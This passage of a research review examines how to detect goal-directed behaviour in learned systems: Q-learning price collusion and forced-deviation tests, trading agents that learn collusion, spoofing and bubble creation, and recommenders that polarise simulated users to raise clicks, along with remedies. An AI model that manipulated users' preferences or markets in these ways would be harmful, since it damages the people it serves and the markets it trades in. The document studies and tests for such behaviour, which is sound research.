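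new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, controls how much one period can change an estimate. The algorithms choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimate.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment and stopped a session once neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, this took 850,000 periods on average. The final profit-gain index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and 0.85 in the main experiment. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Letting one seller enter and leave the market at random hindered the algorithms most, lowering the index to below 0.60.

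### Forcing a price cut

These prices could be a mistake if neither algorithm learned that undercutting the other would be profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test on the finished strategies. For a single period, they made one algorithm charge whatever price would earn it the most in that period. They then gave it back control and watched both sellers.

When both algorithms had been charging 1.78 and the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period, whether the forced cut had been large or small. The overridden algorithm charged about 1.55 in that period. Both then raised their prices again, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven periods.

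Economists call the low prices that follow a price cut a punishment because these prices make the cut unprofitable. A seller that drops its price from 1.78 to 1.60 gains 323. If both sellers charge 1.55 in the next period, each earns about 2,540, which is 690 less than before the cut. Even discounted by 0.95, that loss is about twice the gain. In the experiment, the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the cutter's discounted profits by 3% to 4%.

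Calvano and colleagues argue that this looks like punishment rather than a disturbed system returning to its resting point. After a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before recovering, which would not be expected if the system were only returning to rest. The overridden algorithm also kept its price low, or lowered it further, as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price had been high. Its table already contained a suitable response to the coming price war.

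The forced-deviation test is the closest thing in economics to a behavioural test of instrumental action. A seller that charges 1.78 gives up 323 in every period by not cutting its price. This is profitable only because of how the rival would respond to a cut. A sales record can't show that response if both sellers keep their prices steady and high, so the test overrides one seller's price to force a cut and show the rival's response.

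Calvano and colleagues also removed the link between a price cut and later losses during training, much as an unlimited battery removes a robot's reason to dock. An algorithm with no memory of past prices can't respond to a cut, and without memory the index was only slightly higher than the coarse price list would produce by rounding. An algorithm that ignores the future loses nothing by provoking a price war. When the researchers reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.16, of which rounding could explain about 0.12. (It rose slightly at even lower discount factors, probably because they also change how fast the algorithm learns.)

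Training responds to what high prices achieve, but the strategy left when training stops may be much simpler than it looks. In a stylised market, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that the most successful Q-learning sellers used a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. With only two prices, a seller following this rule charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for one period, and then both return to the high price because their prices matched. This simple rule can therefore pass a forced-deviation test and work as a threat, even though the policy doesn't need to represent the rival, the future or the threat itself.

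Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, sets a stricter standard, under which punishment is strong evidence of an attempt to keep prices high only if it costs the punisher short-run profit. Matching a rival's price cut may just be normal competition, because a seller will often earn more by doing so. The algorithms that started at 1.78 don't clearly meet this standard. Against a rival charging 1.55, the most profitable price for that period is about 1.51, so the punisher lost no short-run profit by going as low as 1.54. Where punishment isn't costly, Dorner suggests looking for restraint, where sellers don't cut their prices despite an obvious short-run gain. The algorithms showed restraint, since each could have earned 10% more in any one period by undercutting.

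If the seller's owner wanted to profit by competing on price, the high prices are an unintended means of profit and go beyond the designed objective. They are an intended means if the owner wanted as much profit as possible, however much customers object.

### Faster learning and weaker threats

If prices change once an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Firms could train their algorithms in a simulator first, but what an algorithm learns with one rival is of limited use with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit-gain index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

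Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether soft actor-critic, a more modern algorithm, would learn faster in the same market. The algorithm uses neural networks instead of a table, so one observation also changes its estimates for similar prices. It can charge any price within a range, and it learns where to experiment more. Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each, which is still nearly six years of hourly prices. The average index was only about 0.3.

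Frick then froze the strategies and forced each algorithm in turn to cut its price. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival usually responded with one period of low prices, and both sellers then raised their prices again in small steps, matching each other. In one typical simulation, the sellers returned to high prices after a small cut but settled near the competitive price after a large one.

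In the other 64% of the simulations, a seller could profit by cutting its price, so no sufficient threat was holding prices up. About a fifth of these simulations contained punishments, but they were too weak to deter the cut. The gains from cutting were typically a few hundredths of a per cent or less when averaged over 100 periods. They were small partly because the prices weren't very high. At an index of about 0.3, both sellers charge around 1.55, and the best possible cut raises profit by less than 1% for one period. An algorithm with noisy results could easily miss a gain of that size, and its owner would lose almost nothing.

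The 36% also needs care, because a price cut can be unprofitable without any threat from the rival. No cut is profitable at the competitive price, and after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to that level, 41% of the forced cuts were unprofitable. An unprofitable cut is evidence of a threat only if prices are well above the competitive level and the rival's response causes the loss. Frick's price paths show such a response in the successful cases, which the percentage alone could not establish.

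### High prices without threats

Some algorithms keep prices high without any threat of retaliation. Frick reports that a different method, proximal policy optimisation, reached an index above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. A rival could have undercut it repeatedly without changing its prices.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, explain one way this can happen. They study bandit algorithms, which estimate the average reward from each action regardless of the situation. Each seller can charge a high or a low price and has no information that a rival exists. Suppose each seller earns 0.7 if both charge the high price and 0.3 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns 0.

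Two identical algorithms that never choose at random will always make the same choice. Both set the high price and receive a reward of 0.7, then both set the low price and receive 0.3. Both estimate that the high price is better, because neither ever receives the reward of 1 for undercutting the other.

The result changes if the algorithms keep making some random choices independently of each other. Against a rival that charges each price half the time, a seller earns 0.65 on average by charging the low price and 0.35 by charging the high one, so it learns to charge the low price. Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical deterministic algorithms of this kind always end up charging high prices, but that high prices never last between algorithms from a broad class that keeps choosing at random. If the randomness fades over time, the outcome depends partly on chance.

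A forced-deviation test should show that no threat of retaliation protects these high prices. After a thousand periods at 0.7, a single reward of 0 would lower the other seller's estimate for the high price by less than 0.001, so that seller would probably keep its price high and the price cut would be profitable.

Hiding rivals' prices from the algorithms is not a reliable way to prevent high prices. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) found that it made little difference in markets with three or five sellers using deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Hiding prices also does not rule out punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn a form of "self-punishment", which stabilises high prices without depending on the rival's actions.

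Prices depend heavily on the choice of algorithm and market. In the simulations by Schlechtinger and colleagues, average prices rose above the monopoly price, which is hard to explain as a clever strategy because the sellers would have earned more by charging less. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used two of the same learning methods, including proximal policy optimisation, and found that prices generally settled nearer the competitive level than with Q-learning. Their deep-learning sellers quickly outperformed Q-learning sellers that had already finished training, so any threats the Q-learning sellers had learned evidently didn't protect them from an unfamiliar rival.

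Several economists suspect that the prices set by Q-learning algorithms also result from poor learning. Deng and colleagues cite Abada and others, who blame insufficient exploration for the results of Calvano and colleagues. Frick describes related work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose algorithms used economic theory to work out what every other price would have earned in each period. When the algorithms had this information, prices typically fell to the competitive level.

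Calvano and colleagues have good answers to the simplest version of this objection, that the algorithms set high prices out of ignorance. If that were so, more exploration should lower prices, but the profit gain tended to be largest when the algorithms explored a lot and learned slowly. In about half of the sessions in the main experiment, each algorithm's final strategy was the best possible response to the other's. On average, an algorithm's profit was only 0.2% below the best it could have earned. Prices also fell when the researchers took away the algorithms' memory or foresight, and it's hard to see why that would happen if ignorance were the cause.

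These answers are incomplete because they take the rival's strategy as given. Two strategies can be excellent responses to each other even if better learners would never have arrived at them. The results of Asker and colleagues suggest that how an algorithm learns partly determines which of several stable outcomes it reaches.

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, question whether the low prices that follow a price cut are a punishment for it. They found that aggressive price wars also follow price rises. Punishing a price rise would serve little purpose, because a seller that raises its price already loses customers to its rival. Some algorithms also settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised any departure from them.

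Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of a stable pair of strategies. Frick goes further and says that a strategy should punish price rises too, because they disrupt the established prices. But that makes the response look less like a threat against undercutting and more like a general reaction to anything unusual. The win-stay, lose-shift rule would react the same way, since it responds to any mismatch. Calvano and colleagues mapped one session in full and found a similar pattern. From any pair of prices except the usual one, both sellers moved towards low prices and then raised them again.

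A general reaction of this kind can still make undercutting unprofitable, so the training loop could favour it for that reason. But it is weaker evidence that the frozen policy distinguishes a rival's cheating from other surprises. The test should force both price rises and price cuts, because cuts alone would not reveal that the reaction is general.

### Traders that hold back

Traders in financial markets can raise their joint profit by trading less, much as sellers can by charging high prices. Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth 10 more than usual. Buying it pushes up its price, so each trader's orders reduce the other's profit. If each maximises its own profit in that period, their combined orders push the price up by about 6.7. If they maximise their joint profit instead, each buys a quarter less and the price rises by only 5.

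In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced these traders with Q-learning algorithms. The simulated market also includes noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who don't react to news about the asset's value, and a market maker who sets the price. Each algorithm observes the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other algorithm's orders. The researchers ended a session only when no strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

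The algorithms learned to hold back and earn higher profits than they would under competition, across a wide range of conditions. Dou and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this.

In markets with little noise and many investors who ignore the news, the algorithms coordinate through the threat of aggressive trading. If the last price moved only moderately in response to the asset's value, both algorithms trade cautiously again. If it moved sharply, which suggests that someone placed a large order, both trade aggressively for a while. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, and Dou and colleagues explain how algorithms can learn it by trial and error. Early in training, the algorithms trade aggressively because their rivals are acting at random. As aggressive trading becomes common, it earns less, and occasional experiments reveal that caution is more profitable after a moderate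 price movement. Cautious trading then makes moderate movements more common, which reinforces the caution. Aggressive trading remains the most profitable response to a sharp movement, so the algorithms keep using it there, and it serves as the punishment.

In noisy markets, an algorithm can infer little from the last price about what the other did, so the price trigger stops working. The algorithms still limit their orders, but because of a shared learning bias. Suppose large orders would earn 12 on average and small ones 10, but profits on large orders vary much more. If a run of good luck raises an algorithm's estimate for large orders to 16, it keeps placing them, and further results bring the estimate back down to 12. If a run of bad luck lowers the estimate to 8, the algorithm switches to small orders and stops collecting the evidence that could correct its mistake. Both algorithms therefore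 come to avoid large orders, and each profits from the other's error. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

Researchers can't distinguish the two mechanisms from profits alone, but they can by changing the market. More noise weakens coordination by threat and strengthens coordination by learning bias. Lowering the discount factor, which gives future profits less weight, also weakens the threat but has little effect on the bias. This helps identify instrumental behaviour, because a trader that is just as cautious after retraining with a lower discount factor was probably not holding back to protect later profits.

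Some critics object to calling any of this collusion. *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that the algorithms have no agreement or intent. This is a reasonable objection to the wording, and perhaps a legal one too. Dou and colleagues also note that the learning bias might not count as collusion under the definition Calvano and colleagues use, which requires rewards and punishments. But whatever the behaviour is called, whether one trader's caution depends on the other's expected response is a factual question.

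### Learning to move the price

Simulated traders have also learned to mislead other traders. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta let an algorithm search for profitable trading strategies in an artificial market, and it discovered price manipulation, which no one had suggested. In 2022, David Byrd found that a simple profit-maximising agent could learn a form of spoofing, in which a trader places orders to create a false impression of demand and profits from the reaction.

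*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a more elaborate case with several algorithms that can plan ahead. The market includes feedback traders, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. When there is a lot of feedback trading, the algorithms learn to create bubbles and exploit them. According to Goldstein (2026), they trade aggressively together to drive the price away from the asset's value, then unwind their positions together, which leads to a crash-like reversal.

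This behaviour is harder to explain as caution or a failure to explore. Buying an overpriced asset makes sense only if someone will later pay more for it, so the early purchases look like a means to the later sale. They go beyond the designed objective if the builders wanted the algorithm to profit from better information about the asset. Training rewarded profit from any source, including the profit the algorithm made through manipulation.

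The order pattern alone is still not proof, since a trader may cancel an order because the market has moved, and several traders may buy at once because they have the same information. An experimenter could retrain the agent in a market where the other traders can't see its orders until they go through, and check whether it stops placing orders it later cancels. For bubbles, the experimenter could replace the feedback traders with traders who don't react to past prices.

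### Testing a live system

A simulated duopoly is well suited to the formal tests because, once both algorithms have stopped learning, treating one as part of the other's environment gives an MDP with 225 states and 15 actions, small enough to calculate a MEG score exactly. An investigator could compare the score for profit in the current period with the score for long-run profit. At a price of 1.78, a seller maximizing current profit would cut to about 1.60, while one maximizing long-run profit would keep its price if the rival would punish a cut. Sellers at a steady price visit only one of the 225 states, so the investigator should start some runs from other pairs of prices.

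The owner of a live trading system could do much of this with a copy of its own algorithm. It could freeze the copy, force a large order in a simulator and record how the algorithm trades afterwards. It could also retrain the copy with less weight on future profits, or with the feedback traders removed. The simulator is again the difficult part, because the owner doesn't have its rivals' algorithms. Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds often train their trading strategies in simulated markets before using them, so some of the necessary tools exist. But a simulator built for training may poorly reproduce the competitors that matter most for this test.

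Outsiders have far less information. Deng and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose details of their pricing systems, and Goldstein says that limited data hinder empirical work on trading algorithms. Outsiders could use published trades or prices to roughly compare device and agent descriptions, but not to run a forced-deviation test.

An outsider could create a deviation by cutting its own price or placing a large order in the real market. This costs money, and an order placed to provoke a reaction might count as manipulation. The result would also be hard to interpret, because a rival that lowers its price may be punishing the cut or responding to a fall in its own costs. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their algorithms with lasting changes in one firm's costs, which would make it similarly hard for the algorithms to interpret each other's prices. In a noisy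 financial market, the tester would need to repeat the deviation many times to detect a response, and the other algorithms might learn from each attempt.

Competition authorities are in a better position because they may be able to demand the software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could subpoena pricing algorithms and test them in a close replica of the industry, which was never possible with human managers. But their experiment with new partners suggests that an authority that tested only one firm's algorithm against a stand-in might see the profit gain fall to 0.20 and wrongly conclude that the algorithm was harmless. To reproduce the coordination, it would need the algorithms of all the firms involved, saved at the same moment, before any of them had learned something new.

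## Recommender systems in simulation

User tampering happens when a recommender system raises its later reward by changing its users' preferences, much as a pricing algorithm can profit from changing how its rivals behave. Researchers have looked for user tampering mainly with simulated users, because they can read those users' preferences directly and decide how the preferences respond to recommendations.

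### Why changing users can pay

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the travel videos that a site recommends and 10% of the gambling videos, but seeing ten gambling videos would raise the rate for gambling to 60%. If the system makes 30 recommendations and all of them are travel videos, it will get 12 clicks on average. If all of them are gambling videos, it will get an average of one click from the first ten and 12 from the next 20, for a total of 13.

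A system that learns only from the next click compares 40% with 10% and recommends travel every time. A system that learns from the total number of clicks gets more of them by switching, but only if it has more than 25 recommendations to make. With fewer, the later clicks don't make up for the ones it loses at the start.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why some preferences might be more profitable than others. A site may have more content that satisfies them, or some preferences may be stronger and so produce more engagement. The researchers also describe training for long-run engagement as a growing trend, with notable work from YouTube and Meta.

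A recommender can also change its users without increasing its own reward. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) cites Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, who found that training on data from people already exposed to recommendations made behaviour more uniform without raising utility. A shift in preferences is therefore weak evidence of user tampering. The experimenter also has to find out whether the recommender would act differently if the shift did not increase its reward.

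### An incentive that an outer loop can reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that can alter their own future inputs. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A recommender that never observes the later effects of its choices may have a hidden incentive to change its users.

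Two very simple tests check which learning methods reveal such incentives. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the square of each error. The best guess for both is 0. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the loss now but makes the other number perfectly predictable later.

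The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

In every round, defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A learner averages 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so a learner that maximises only the current round's reward, as intended, should defect.

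Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Their rewards had not changed, and each learner still adjusted only to its immediate results. But the outer loop copied the learners that happened to cooperate, because they had better results when it compared them.

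Q-learning can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. With a discount factor of 0, it failed in three of five runs, where it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time. It seldom changed its move, so cooperation usually followed earlier cooperation and came to be associated with the higher rewards. Designers therefore can't rely on a short horizon in the reward to produce short-sighted behaviour.

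Context swapping, a remedy for this, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its investment. This reduced failures to close to the ordinary level in both tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and the shortest interval between replacements.

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news site. The recommender picks an article for each visitor, and the visitor's interest in that topic then rises. Visitors who like the top article also become more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender predicted clicks more accurately, and readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

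In this simulation, more accurate recommenders change readers more regardless of training method, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They suggest that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive to change readers. Context swapping, which had worked in the simple tests, did not work in this simulation.

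A company could create a similar outer loop without noticing. Its engineers might train every version of a recommender on the next click, then keep whichever version got the most clicks over a month. That choice would favour versions that change users in ways that increase their clicks, even if no version had learned to optimise for anything beyond the next click.

### A recommender that polarises its users

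In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call user tampering learnable if a recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' preferences. They say a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy differs from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. This second definition resembles the test of the cleaning robot with an unlimited battery.

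The simulated recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its inputs are how many articles it has offered from each source and how many the user clicked, and it earns 1 point per click. The five users differ in how likely they are to click. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability for an article from either of the other sources.

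Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a form of polarisation into their simulation. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user becomes more likely to click on left-wing articles, up to a probability of 0.75. The same happens in reverse with right-wing users, while centrists don't change.

A Q-learning recommender learned a strategy with three phases for left-wing users:

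1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly offered centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it mainly offered right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly offered left-wing articles to a user who was now more likely to click.

Made-up figures show how this can increase total clicks. If eight right-wing articles raise the strong left user's probability of clicking a left-wing article from 0.4 to 0.75, the recommender loses 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks by showing them, but gains 15 × 0.35 = 5.25 from fifteen left-wing articles afterwards.

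The recommender did the opposite with right-wing users and simply gave centrists what they liked. It also used the three phases on users who were not included in training, such as one who started at 0.5 for left-wing articles and 0.05 for the rest. Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern and don't report training the comparison policy in their definition. The inference is still strong. A few right-wing articles could help to identify a user, but after that there is no other obvious reason to recommend several more articles that the user dislikes.

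A much simpler policy, which chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stayed with the most successful one, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy although a safer one was about as good. But the simple policy also polarised people by accident, since about three of its ten random articles would have come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the learned policy's reward came from polarisation.

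### Measuring and penalising the shift

Carroll and colleagues asked whether a designer could detect this kind of influence before deploying a recommender. They represented each simulated user's preference as a direction on a circle. Users started near 130 degrees, and their choices became more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. The simulation used a model from economics in which users gradually moved towards preferences they expected to be easier to satisfy with the available content.

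Carroll and colleagues judged each recommender by how well its recommendations suited users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. They treat the last two as "safe", meaning only that a designer has some reason to trust them. They trained the penalised recommenders on the sum of all three measures.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
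|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Training for long-run engagement raised engagement by 31%, but with content that had no value by the users' original preferences. The next-step recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but by less. The difference between the two shifts is better evidence of tampering than the shift itself. Economists lower a pricing algorithm's discount factor for the same reason, to see whether its high prices depend on later profit.

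The penalty nearly removed the long-run recommender's harm by these measures. It also reduced engagement by 30% compared with the unpenalised long-run system, which a company would surely notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Compared with the ordinary next-step system, the loss was only 8%.

Designers can't observe real users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from records of what the simulated users saw and chose. The network's estimates ranked the recommenders correctly, but they were least accurate for the one it was most important to catch. This was an unpenalised recommender that had trained on the network's predictions, and the network estimated its total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. For the penalised recommender, the estimate was 15.15 and the true figure was 15.52.

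Random recommendations are also a debatable stand-in for natural development, and any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related limit that allows some influence. It compares users' expected preferences under a recommender with those under a baseline policy, then caps the change in one step and the total over time. Where nobody can observe preferences, it suggests comparing the choices people would make in a fixed situation.

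### Language models as recommenders and as users

Newer recommenders can use a language model to plan. In *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), a language model picks categories of content and a reinforcement learning policy chooses items within them. The policy trains in a simulator built from logged data, in which users can lose interest and leave. Such a system could learn user tampering only if the simulated users' tastes can change. Otherwise, it can learn only to keep users from leaving.

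Language models can also simulate users. *Thought-Augmented Planning for LLM-Powered Interactive Recommender Agent* (2025) gives a language model a query, a user profile and the item the user is looking for, then has it respond to recommendations. This is a reasonable way to test whether a recommender finds the right item, but a poor way to look for tampering, because the experimenter has fixed what the user wants.

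*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a profile, a memory of recent choices and a full history. The user periodically reflects on that history to update the profile, so recommendations can alter later preferences without an equation that specifies how. But the assumptions about how people change then come from the language model, where they are harder to inspect than in an equation. The review *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) treats the match between simulated and real behaviour as a critical part of simulator design, and *Thought-Augmented Planning* acknowledges that a gap remains.

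### Rewarding predicted clicks

One remedy, proposed by Everitt, Carey and colleagues in *Agent Incentives*, is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The model describes the user's opinions before the recommendation. In the causal diagram, the recommendation still changes the user's later opinions, but no arrow leads from those opinions to the reward, so the recommender appears to have no incentive to control them.

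Kenton and colleagues show that this conclusion depends on where the model comes from. Developers commonly fit such models to the past behaviour of users, some of whom had already changed in response to recommendations. The fitted model then contains information about how people change:

how people respond to content → clicks in the records → predicted clicks → recommendations

Suppose that on one site, people who watch a conspiracy video become more interested in similar ones, while on another site they lose interest. A model fitted to the first site's records could predict many clicks for a conspiracy video, and one fitted to the second site's records could predict few. Two identical recommenders, each trained on a different model's predictions, would behave differently, even though neither was ever rewarded for a real click. Each would have adapted to how its users change, which Kenton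 and colleagues interpret as a sign that the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way.

The original diagram omits this dependence because it shows what influences the predicted clicks on one occasion, not what determined the prediction rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust such diagrams only if the rules for everything except the decisions are independent of one another. An experimenter could check a simulated recommender by changing how users respond to content, refitting the click model and retraining the recommender. If the recommendations change, the incentive analysis is incomplete.

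A positive result wouldn't show whether the recommender is steering towards changes in people's preferences or away from them. Carroll and colleagues' penalised recommender should also adapt to how people change, because it has to predict what would shift their preferences to avoid shifting them.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a stricter version of the remedy. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as people's preferences are. In training, the recommender is rewarded only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, the designers calculate the reward each action would receive if preferences developed as they would under some default behaviour. They can hold preferences at their starting point, assume a rule for natural drift, or simulate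 a default policy such as random recommendations.

In a small example, an agent can take a long path to an ice cream for a reward of 1, or push someone who is blocking a short path into a river and go that way for a reward of 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, but an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its training calculates rewards as if the person were still blocking the short one. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes it didn't aim to cause.

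Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news simulation with 10 types of reader and 10 types of article. All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in readers' interests. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first but eventually led to more change than doing nothing.

The design work is a greater burden than the computing time. Designers need a causal model of the user and a way to observe preferences, and they must decide which parts of a person a recommender may influence. They also need a simulator, because experiments alone can't identify the effects the method must separate beyond a single step. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out a further drawback of holding preferences at their starting point. If someone became interested in politics independently, the recommender would still treat them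 as uninterested.

Removing the incentive didn't stop readers' interests from drifting in the rerun. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which they consider hard to prove.

### What the modeller assumes about people

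The simulations make conflicting assumptions about how articles affect readers. In the news simulation, an article makes a reader more interested in its topic. In the political simulation, an article from the other side strengthens the reader's existing leaning. A recommender that learned to make left-wing users more left-wing by showing them right-wing articles would have the opposite effect on readers in the news simulation.

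Users may also react to being influenced. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), opinions run from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). If a user always clicks, their opinion settles at

η × initial opinion + (1 − η) × recommended opinion

where η measures how strongly the user's initial opinion holds them back. With η at 0.4, someone who starts at −1 and sees only articles at 1 ends up at 0.2. Under another clicking policy, the same person's opinion returns to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) finds that a user who clicks less over time can limit the drift better than one with a fixed clicking rate, at least if everyone else stays passive. An earlier model in which everyone always clicks could therefore exaggerate what a recommender can achieve.

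Researchers have acknowledged this limitation. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in their news simulation occurs by construction, and Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans greatly simplified polarisation, though they based the effect on studies of social media users. The results are still not trivial, because nobody programmed the Q-learning recommender to identify users, polarise them and then satisfy them. The experiments show that standard algorithms can learn user tampering if people respond in certain ways. Experiments on live platforms are needed to find out whether people do respond that way, and whether any recommender in use has learned to exploit it.

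### Scoring the recommender and drawing its boundary

An investigator using MacDermott and colleagues' MEG score on a recommender whose goal is unknown would have to choose variables the goal might concern. These could include users' political views a month later, but not the recommendations themselves. The investigator would also need a set of candidate utility functions over those variables, the recommender's policy or a record of its choices, and a way to run other policies on the same users or on good simulations of them.

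Even the political simulation would be hard to score. The recommender observes six counts, which can take about 1.9 million combinations, while CliffWorld has 40 squares. The published algorithm also assumes that a system observes the full state of its environment, but this recommender observes users' clicks and not their preferences.

A high score would need a further check. If a recommender shows people what they already like and this strengthens their tastes, a goal of strengthening tastes will predict its choices well even if the effect is accidental. The investigator could train a second copy with users whose preferences never change, then score it on ordinary simulated users. If the copy scored as high as the original, the original's influence on preferences would probably be a side effect.

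The result also depends on where testers draw the system's boundary. The ranking model might stay fixed during the day but retrain every night on clicks that its own recommendations helped to produce. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a two-step loop, in which developers optimise a model and its deployment then changes the data. Such a loop can change users considerably without steering them towards profitable behaviour. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, from an optimal one, which has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces.

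Suppose a model predicts that a share p of users will click on political articles. The site shows more politics when p is high, so the share who actually click becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. If the model starts at p = 0, retraining moves it to 0.2, then 0.32, and eventually to 0.5, where prediction and behaviour match. But the average squared error there is 0.25, compared with 0.20 at p = 0. Retraining has moved users towards the point where they are hardest to predict, so this loop does not aim to make them predictable.

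An outer loop that compared several versions by their long-run error would favour p = 0 or p = 1 and could therefore steer users to an extreme. If that selection happens automatically, the system boundary should include it. An investigator who retrained a single version on the next click might find no sign of tampering, even though the company's monthly choice among versions was rewarding it. Users belong outside the boundary, because the question is what the system does to them, but they can't be treated as a fixed environment. Their interests change both because of the recommender and for unrelated reasons, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models both kinds of shift.

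## What records of deployed systems show

Outside researchers can rarely run these tests on a system in use. They usually have only a record of what it did, such as the prices a shop charged, the videos a site recommended or the crashes a car was in. They don't have its policy or the reward used to train it, and they can seldom change its surroundings to see how it responds.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Another car had hit the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light in Atlanta. The report describes the lane, the damage and a passenger's alleged injury, with the exact date and the street names blacked out. A reader could not work out from it what the driving software would have done if the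 other car had come from the side.

Large numbers of such reports can show how often something happens. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. But a policy that weighs the danger to other people could have the same crash rate as one that just drives slowly.

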